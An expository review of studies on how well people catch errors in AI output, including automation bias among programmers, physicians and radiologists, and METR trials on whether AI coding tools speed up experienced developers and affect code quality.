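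Counting unchecked work as useless is too pessimistic. In Huang and colleagues' example, unchecked AI gets 65% of tasks right, and a correct answer is useful whether or not anyone checks it. A better model would multiply the amount of unchecked work by its accuracy and subtract the harm from its errors. Whether more unchecked output helps or harms would then depend on how reliable the AI is and how bad its errors are.

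The claim that verification stays scarce is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues define verification as the checking that people still can't automate, so once software can perform a check, such as running a program's tests, they count it as execution. Their definition doesn't settle how much of today's checking will remain human work. They expect AI checkers to create false confidence, because a checker and the system it checks may share blind spots. That risk is real, but different systems, or a mix of AI and conventional tests, need not make all the same mistakes.

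As early evidence, they point out that the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results that people could check in seconds. This fits their argument, but early models were also better at short tasks than long ones.

### What would test these theories?

Part of Huang and colleagues' argument has some support. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people online judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, as they should if they weigh the effort of checking against the chance of an error. The reduced effort lowered their accuracy only modestly. But they trusted their own judgment too much, which a purely rational worker would not do, and when the AI was confident they would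 have done better simply to follow it.

To test Huang and colleagues' model directly, researchers would measure employees' manual speed and checking skill, for example with planted errors, and then randomly give some of them a more accurate AI. The model predicts that quality will fall among fast workers who check poorly, as long as the AI is still less accurate than they are. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see any sharp switches, because an average over many workers would look smooth.

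Catalini and colleagues call their predictions testable too. They expect pay to shift towards people who verify AI output and accept liability for it, and to fall for complex work whose results are easy to measure, however much training it once required. Wage data could show whether this happens. Researchers could also track the hours people spend checking each unit of AI output and the defects that blind audits find later. If checking hours per unit kept falling and defects per unit didn't rise, human verification would not be the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe.

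## How well do people catch AI errors, and what helps them?

People often miss AI errors even when they know the output may contain them. In one recent experiment, programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in code from an AI agent, and they were usually confident about the ones they missed. Automation bias explains part of this, but checking is also hard in ways that writing or programming is not.

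### Why checking differs from making

It is much harder to know when to stop checking a report than when to stop writing one, because a writer can usually tell when the report is finished, or at least good enough. A checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes this difference in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026).

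Suppose one report in ten contains an error, and a careful reading finds 60% of errors. After a reading that finds nothing, there is still a 4.3% chance that the report is wrong (0.04 / 0.94). A second reading that also finds nothing lowers this chance to 1.7%, though the drop is smaller if the reader tends to overlook the same things. Whether a second reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do, and on the error and detection rates, which a real checker almost never knows.

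Checking is also discouraging work, because an hour of it may show only that the draft was fine, whereas writing produces visible progress. Feigh compares checking to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect to find nothing. If the checker finds a mistake, somebody has to correct it and check again, and people are less likely to fix mistakes that take a lot of work.

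People who read a draft also know it less well than if they had written it. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies showing that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. People also find a claim more credible when it is easy to read, and AI text is usually easy to read whether or not it is right.

Long before generative AI, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looks Fine to Me*. Two years later, the cognitive engineer David Woods described what he called the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the machine makes the decision in practice but the person remains responsible for it. For example, a clerk who signs 200 AI-written decisions a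 day has to answer for decisions the AI made.

### Experiments with known errors

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the tests provided, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

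Participants readily noticed the defects that made the tests fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so high confidence was a poor sign that the work was right.

People took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. They also spent more of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), which suggests that they were reading and thinking, work that a manager who judged effort by keystrokes would miss. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

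Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and the experiment found no lasting improvement after a visible failure.

Professionals also follow wrong advice in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

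The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

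The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect among 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, after seeing ratings they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

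| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment didn't use a real AI system, and a product that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust over time. The results show how strongly a suggestion can influence an expert, but not how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

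People also judge the same mistake differently when they think an AI made it. In an experiment described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong grade. Some believed that another teacher had given the grade, and others that an AI had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often, but teachers were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology challenged the harsh AI grades least.

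gentic.news' *Wharton Study* reports on three experiments in which 1,372 participants followed correct AI suggestions 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. The gap shows that participants had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. People who ask an AI for help may also be those who don't know the answer, which would make its errors harder for them to spot.

More effort doesn't always help people catch AI errors. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes another set of studies, in which nurses did not reliably recognise whether AI predictions about patients were right. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that lack of effort was not the reason. The AI seems to have changed how the nurses thought about the patient.

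### Does a better AI make people check less?

A worker has less reason to check a tool that is rarely wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the effect of this on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from the applicants' scores in an international skills survey. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The AIs were prediction programs, not chatbots. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and could practise with feedback and earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

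Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed the recommendation less often. They also made better judgments on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They made a larger share of correct decisions too, but that difference could be due to chance. Experienced recruiters produced most of the advantage because they were more willing to disagree with the AI and more often right when they did.

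This only weakly supports giving people worse tools. Recruiters with either imperfect AI did better than those with none, and recruiters with the perfect AI did best, even though they sometimes overruled it. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people also made less effort when GPT-4o was confident, but the better information more than made up for this, so showing them the AI's full assessment was still worthwhile.

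People can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If both rest on the same faint shadow in an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

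The mammography and X-ray results are compatible because the mammography experiment measured what happened when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while the X-ray experiment measured average performance. A doctor who sometimes accepts bad advice and sometimes rejects good advice may end up performing no better with AI than without it. Simply telling such a doctor to trust AI less would lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

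### How often do people skip the check?

In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 66% of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*). The 66% includes anyone who did this even once, so the share of output that goes unchecked may be much lower.

The survey also found that 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had presented AI-generated material as their own. This makes errors harder to catch, because colleagues who don't know that AI wrote a document can't adjust how carefully they read it.

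In a 2025 survey by Lee and co-authors, knowledge workers nevertheless said their critical thinking was moving from producing work to verifying it, as Feigh notes. Workers can think harder about verification than before and still leave a lot unchecked, particularly if AI has given them more to check.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or once the AI had done well several times. Some deliberately accepted output without checking it. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, including one whose AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

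Some reviewers have too much to read. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe organisations where people who know little about a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in half an hour or less, which an expert then needs hours to correct. They estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work on a document and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed. Overloaded reviewers sometimes let documents through without proper checks. The percentages are rough impressions from a panel discussion. But if reports arrive three times as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have a third as much time for each report.

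Unchecked errors have reached clients and courts. Lockey and Gillespie recount that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia apologised for several AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the Australian government. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to check a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real.

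Many other lawyers have since filed invented citations. These are among the easiest AI errors to catch, since a legal database shows within a minute whether a case exists. Finding out that a real case doesn't support the lawyer's argument takes much longer. Counts of invented citations are therefore probably a better measure of skipped checks than of how many errors AI-assisted filings contain overall.

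### How accuracy can stay level while people catch fewer errors

Giving the checker an AI assistant can make people repeat the AI's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

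Some participants worked alone, while others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. The researchers compared the groups' answers with those Sonnet gave on its own. "Catching" an error here means answering correctly where Sonnet was wrong. Those who worked alone never saw Sonnet's answer, so this is not quite the same as finding a mistake in a draft.

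The groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when they worked alone, but on only 20.6% when they had the three suggestions. Yet their overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. The table below converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Correct answers by people | Where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
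|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With three suggestions | 545 | 72 | 617 |

The assistant added 47 correct answers on the left and removed 55 on the right. If an employer already has Sonnet's answers, the 47 extra correct answers add nothing. A human checker is useful on the 127 questions where people could have corrected the AI, and the assistant reduced those to 72. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this loss and conclude that the assistant made no difference.

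Another kind of assistance had a similar effect. Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini answered 96% of the parts, so people mostly read its answers instead of working out their own.

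Offering alternatives wasn't enough to make people think independently either. Sonnet gave three suggestions, and sometimes its preferred answer was wrong but one of the others was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion picked the right one in a test of spotting lies, and 16% did in a test of judging which reply a person preferred.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. They also chose questions that current models find difficult, so AI errors were far more common than in most office work. On some factual questions, the assistants couldn't search the web, although the AI systems used for comparison could. Accuracy on one such set fell by 26 points with the three suggestions, and much of that drop may be due to poorer advice.

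However, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the same pattern. People saw two suggestions on questions where the AI was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, but this was mostly because they accepted correct suggestions, and they had not become good at overruling wrong ones.

### Source links and explanations

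Links to sources should make AI answers easier to check, because readers can compare claims with the evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical AI tool that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to them in its answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions about skin diseases, then saw the tool's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

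The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the tool gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the tool's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

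A link can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary whether a source seemed supportive, so the causation could partly run the other way, with physicians reading a source more generously because they already found the answer persuasive. The study also had no group that saw the answers without sources, so it can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the links.

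Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion may work better. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict, and so had to judge the evidence themselves. Judging evidence takes longer than accepting an answer, so this approach suits decisions where an error would do a lot of harm.

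Explanations of the AI's reasoning have been less useful. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimates were extremely imprecise, but other studies have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites one study in which visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased recommendations and another in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the AI. Feigh mentions a study in which the AI's reasoning helped people find its mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed more help.

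A model that has misread the evidence will often give a plausible argument for the wrong conclusion, and the reader then has to check both the argument and the conclusion.

### Marking doubtful answers

Warnings about specific answers have had better results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had some training in AI. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus a percentage and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. The lights were based on ratings from three language models from different families.

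Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the note and the lights together, so it can't show which helped. Its design may also have favoured the lights. Other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher put into ChatGPT's answer more easily than one they would have made themselves, and in practice some errors are ones they would also have made.

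The warning doesn't have to be very detailed. Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers did about as well when they saw the AI's confidence as one of three levels as when they saw the exact probability. When a person had to make every decision, either format was clearly better than no AI assessment.

Warnings can point people only to errors in answers that a system rates as uncertain, and wrong answers from the recent models that Kelly and colleagues tested seldom included any expression of doubt. A green light could make a wrong answer more dangerous than no light would, just as a source that only appears to support it can. A useful trial would report how often people caught the errors marked green, as well as the average score.

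### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People might catch more errors if they decided on an answer before seeing the AI's, because they would at least notice a disagreement and know which part of the answer to examine. There is still little evidence for this with generative AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved physicians' diagnoses compared with ordinary resources, but physicians using AI in either way did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

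Committing to an answer first also doesn't protect people completely. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians did this, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the tool was wrong.

The method is also slow. If somebody has to write a full report before reading the AI's version, the AI saves no time. The method makes more sense for short judgments, such as whether to approve a claim or whether a scan looks abnormal. For longer work, a person could write down the expected answer or the three most important figures in advance, but none of the studies here tested this.

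### Training and feedback

General training in AI doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. The physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and the teachers who felt most confident with technology were among the least likely to correct a harsh AI grade. Neither result proves that training is useless, since the physicians' trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

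Practice with feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how well their solutions had performed. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their confidence barely changed, so the feedback seems to have improved their work without making them better judges of it. But every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the interface or learning that the tasks contained traps.

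Dell'Acqua's recruiters also had practice rounds with feedback, and those with the 75% AI learned to work with it better. A company could do something similar by giving staff old cases in which it knows where the AI went wrong, then showing them which errors they missed. This would teach them the particular mistakes their tool makes, which a general course on AI may not do.

### Sending only some cases to people

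Another approach is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send people the rest, so that nobody has to stay alert through hundreds of correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements in their fact-checking experiment and found this one the most accurate. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because those assessments contained little useful information.

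Their result was obtained with GPT-4o, and it depended on an AI whose confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

Shi and colleagues had less success on their harder questions. Choosing the right answer whenever either the people or Sonnet had it would have given 78% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and kinds of assistance, even the best selection rule for each combination gave results that averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the people or Sonnet alone, whichever was more accurate.

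The AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to find some doubtful answers, but when confidence decides which questions go to people, many confident errors never reach them, and they get many questions that the AI had already answered correctly. Agreement among people was an even weaker signal, at 64%.

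The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar have argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles instead of both working on every image (RSNA, 2025). The X-ray experiment supports them, since Agarwal and colleagues concluded that either a radiologist or the AI should usually handle a case alone. For example, an AI could read the clearly normal scans, which would leave radiologists more time for the others. The hospital would still need people to recheck a random sample of the AI's cases, because otherwise nobody would find out if its confident readings started to go wrong.

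### Using AI as the checker

AI can also look for errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools check them. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so running several systems catches considerably more than running only the best one.

Litvak had created all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. A deletion leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so human readers probably often miss it too. The test didn't count false alarms. A tool that finds 71 real errors could save a reviewer a lot of time if it also reports 30 false ones, but not if it reports 3,000.

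People may also work differently when they know an AI will check the result. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. In both groups, a caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned an extra dollar.

People with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). Among captions of the same length, those written for the AI grader scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether people or GPT-4o graded them. People with the AI grader were also about twice as likely to use outside tools such as ChatGPT, but this doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better.

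The fall in quality is small, and it appears after adjusting for length. A customer who values longer captions might not mind it. The experiment also took place in November 2024 with people who had no lasting relationship with an employer. But GPT-4o graded every caption for $11.67, not counting a day of programming, while the human graders cost $6,480. Employers will therefore be tempted to use AI graders even if workers take somewhat less care. Testing the grader on old work would not reveal that change, because the people who did that work expected a human to read it.

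## Does AI speed up experienced programmers, and is their code as good?

In early 2025, AI made a group of experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. Newer tools probably save such programmers time, but nobody has reliably measured how much. The evidence on code quality is mixed. Open-source projects that adopted an AI code editor ended up with more complicated code, but in a controlled experiment, programmers extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as code written without AI.

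### The early-2025 trial

Several earlier experiments had found that AI sped programmers up. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task in the summer of 2024 and estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. But the researchers chose the task, and people know their own projects much better than an assigned exercise.

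*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which studied 16 developers doing their own work. They regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code.

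Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours per task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, but mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

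| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been anywhere from slight to large. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

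The measured times came from the developers' own records, which were accurate enough even though their estimates were wrong. For tasks with screen recordings, the length of the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, and the developers' records gave 24%. The developers knew how long a task had taken them but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the AI and reviewed its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

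By a rough calculation, a task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI. About 11 of those minutes go to reviewing and cleaning up, and 5 to waiting. The remaining 103 minutes are already more than the task takes by hand, so prompting, idle time and other work used up all the time saved on coding and searching.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, so much of the time they spent asking for suggestions, waiting for them and reading them produced nothing they used. One reported spending at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undoing all the changes and solving it by hand. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

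The developers' expertise also made AI less useful. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task, where they needed little help. They also knew things nobody had written down, for example that a strange line of code had to stay so the program could still read old data. These explanations are tentative because they rest partly on interviews and on comparisons between small groups of tasks.

Developers were free not to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so over-optimism is a likely reason they used it even when it slowed them down. They overestimated its benefit in general, but they could tell which tasks suited it better. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, and the less help they expected, the greater the slowdown.

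Developers disagreed about whether AI reduced their effort, but 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Some may have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier.

The trial provides little evidence that more practice would have helped. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer initially recorded as having more experience than that was faster with AI. A second developer later told the researchers that he had forgotten to report over 100 hours of earlier use. He had been slower with AI, and counting him in the experienced group reduces its speed-up to about zero.

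The result is now mainly of historical interest as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests that newer tools had started to save time. In February 2026, METR published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

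The true savings were probably larger, because many of the people and tasks that AI helped most never entered the trial. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 5% for five of them and by 50% for the other five, an average saving of 27.5%. If she keeps three of the 50% tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will measure an average saving of about 18%.

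One participant said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI again to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

Unfinished tasks may have added to the problem. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers mostly gave up on the hardest ones, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

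*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate how much this matters. In METR's published data, AI reduced the time per task by 6% overall. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those at the top of the observed range. Under those assumptions, the overall saving would be about 20%.

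TFD deliberately uses assumptions that lead to a high figure, but that figure isn't an upper limit. For the tasks that would have taken 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the saving would have been 90%, far above any saving observable in the data. Nobody knows how common such tasks were. METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how much the benefit from AI had grown.

A popular explanation for why studies of AI coding disagree, conjectured in *Vibe Coding*, is that AI helps with new code but the benefit shrinks or reverses in mature projects. The slowdown in METR's first trial fits this. But the new developers in the second trial worked on more varied projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The confidence intervals overlap too much for this to refute the conjecture, and no study has yet tested it directly.

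### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. It asked about both because saving time on a task doesn't help much if the task wasn't worth doing. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answer for value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

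Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher used to need a 40-hour week for one analysis. With AI, she finishes it in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building dashboards and charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards and charts are worth half as much as the analysis, her work is only 1.5 times as valuable.

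Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected, or AI may have helped them less.

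Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, under way at that time, found that developers were slower with AI. Both could be right, since the survey covered different people and a wider range of work, but the contrast is a reason to doubt people's memories.

The sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been keener to answer. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because nobody had to pay and it had used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

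The amount of code people produce is also a poor measure of value. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. That gain is large, but his estimate is much closer to two times than to eight.

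### Comparing one model with another

Researchers can avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR piloted this method in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigning each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model.

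People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so changing only the model made people about 1.8 times as fast.

The pilot doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. On this task, Fable 5 would have made people about 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had made them 1.5 times as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had given no advantage. The result also comes from a single task that people can check quickly, because a computer can time the program after every change. Work that someone has to read and judge may benefit less from a better model.

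Evidence from inside AI companies could help answer this question, but outsiders often can't examine it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

### Is the code as good?

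In METR's first trial, developers mostly protected quality by spending time on it. Another programmer normally reviewed their finished work, and making the changes the reviewer asked for took 15 minutes on average for tasks with AI and 9 minutes for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues also saw no obvious difference in quality. The developers knew their projects' high standards and cleaned up AI code before submitting it, so part of the slowdown was time spent keeping the code good.

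In the second trial, some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. For example, they might write more or fewer tests or more or less documentation. Comparing only the times would miss these differences.

Code from an agent working alone often needs more work even when it runs correctly. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions by recent agents that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The best agents have since become much more capable, so the share may now be lower.

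People who use agents can filter out or repair such code before anyone else sees it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 567 pull requests that developers generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Projects accepted 83.8% of them. The developers chose which tasks to give the agent and which results to submit, so this figure doesn't contradict METR's.

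### Code after several months, and after a handover

Acceptance doesn't show whether code will be easy to change later, but two studies examined this. He et al. followed 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. They used a difference-in-differences method to compare these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't visibly adopted it. Every month, a program scanned each project's code for possible faults, repeated passages and complexity (how hard the code is for a person to follow).

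*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment run in late 2024 with 151 people, nearly all professional programmers. First, 76 of them added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, about half with AI and half without. Then each of the other 75 received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

| Measure | Study and period | Difference with AI |
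|---|---|---|
| Warnings of possible faults | He and colleagues, months after adoption | 30% more |
| Complexity of the code | He and colleagues, months after adoption | 42% higher |
| Share of repeated code | He and colleagues, months after adoption | No clear difference |
| Time the next programmer needed | Borg and colleagues, one handover | No clear difference |
| Quality of the next programmer's code | Borg and colleagues, one handover | No clear difference |

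He et al. concluded that growth in the amount of code explained much of the increase in warnings in the Cursor projects. For example, if a program grows from 10,000 to 13,000 lines and its warnings rise from 100 to 130, it has 30% more warnings but the same number per line. But adopting Cursor made the code about 9% more complex even after they took its size into account.

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

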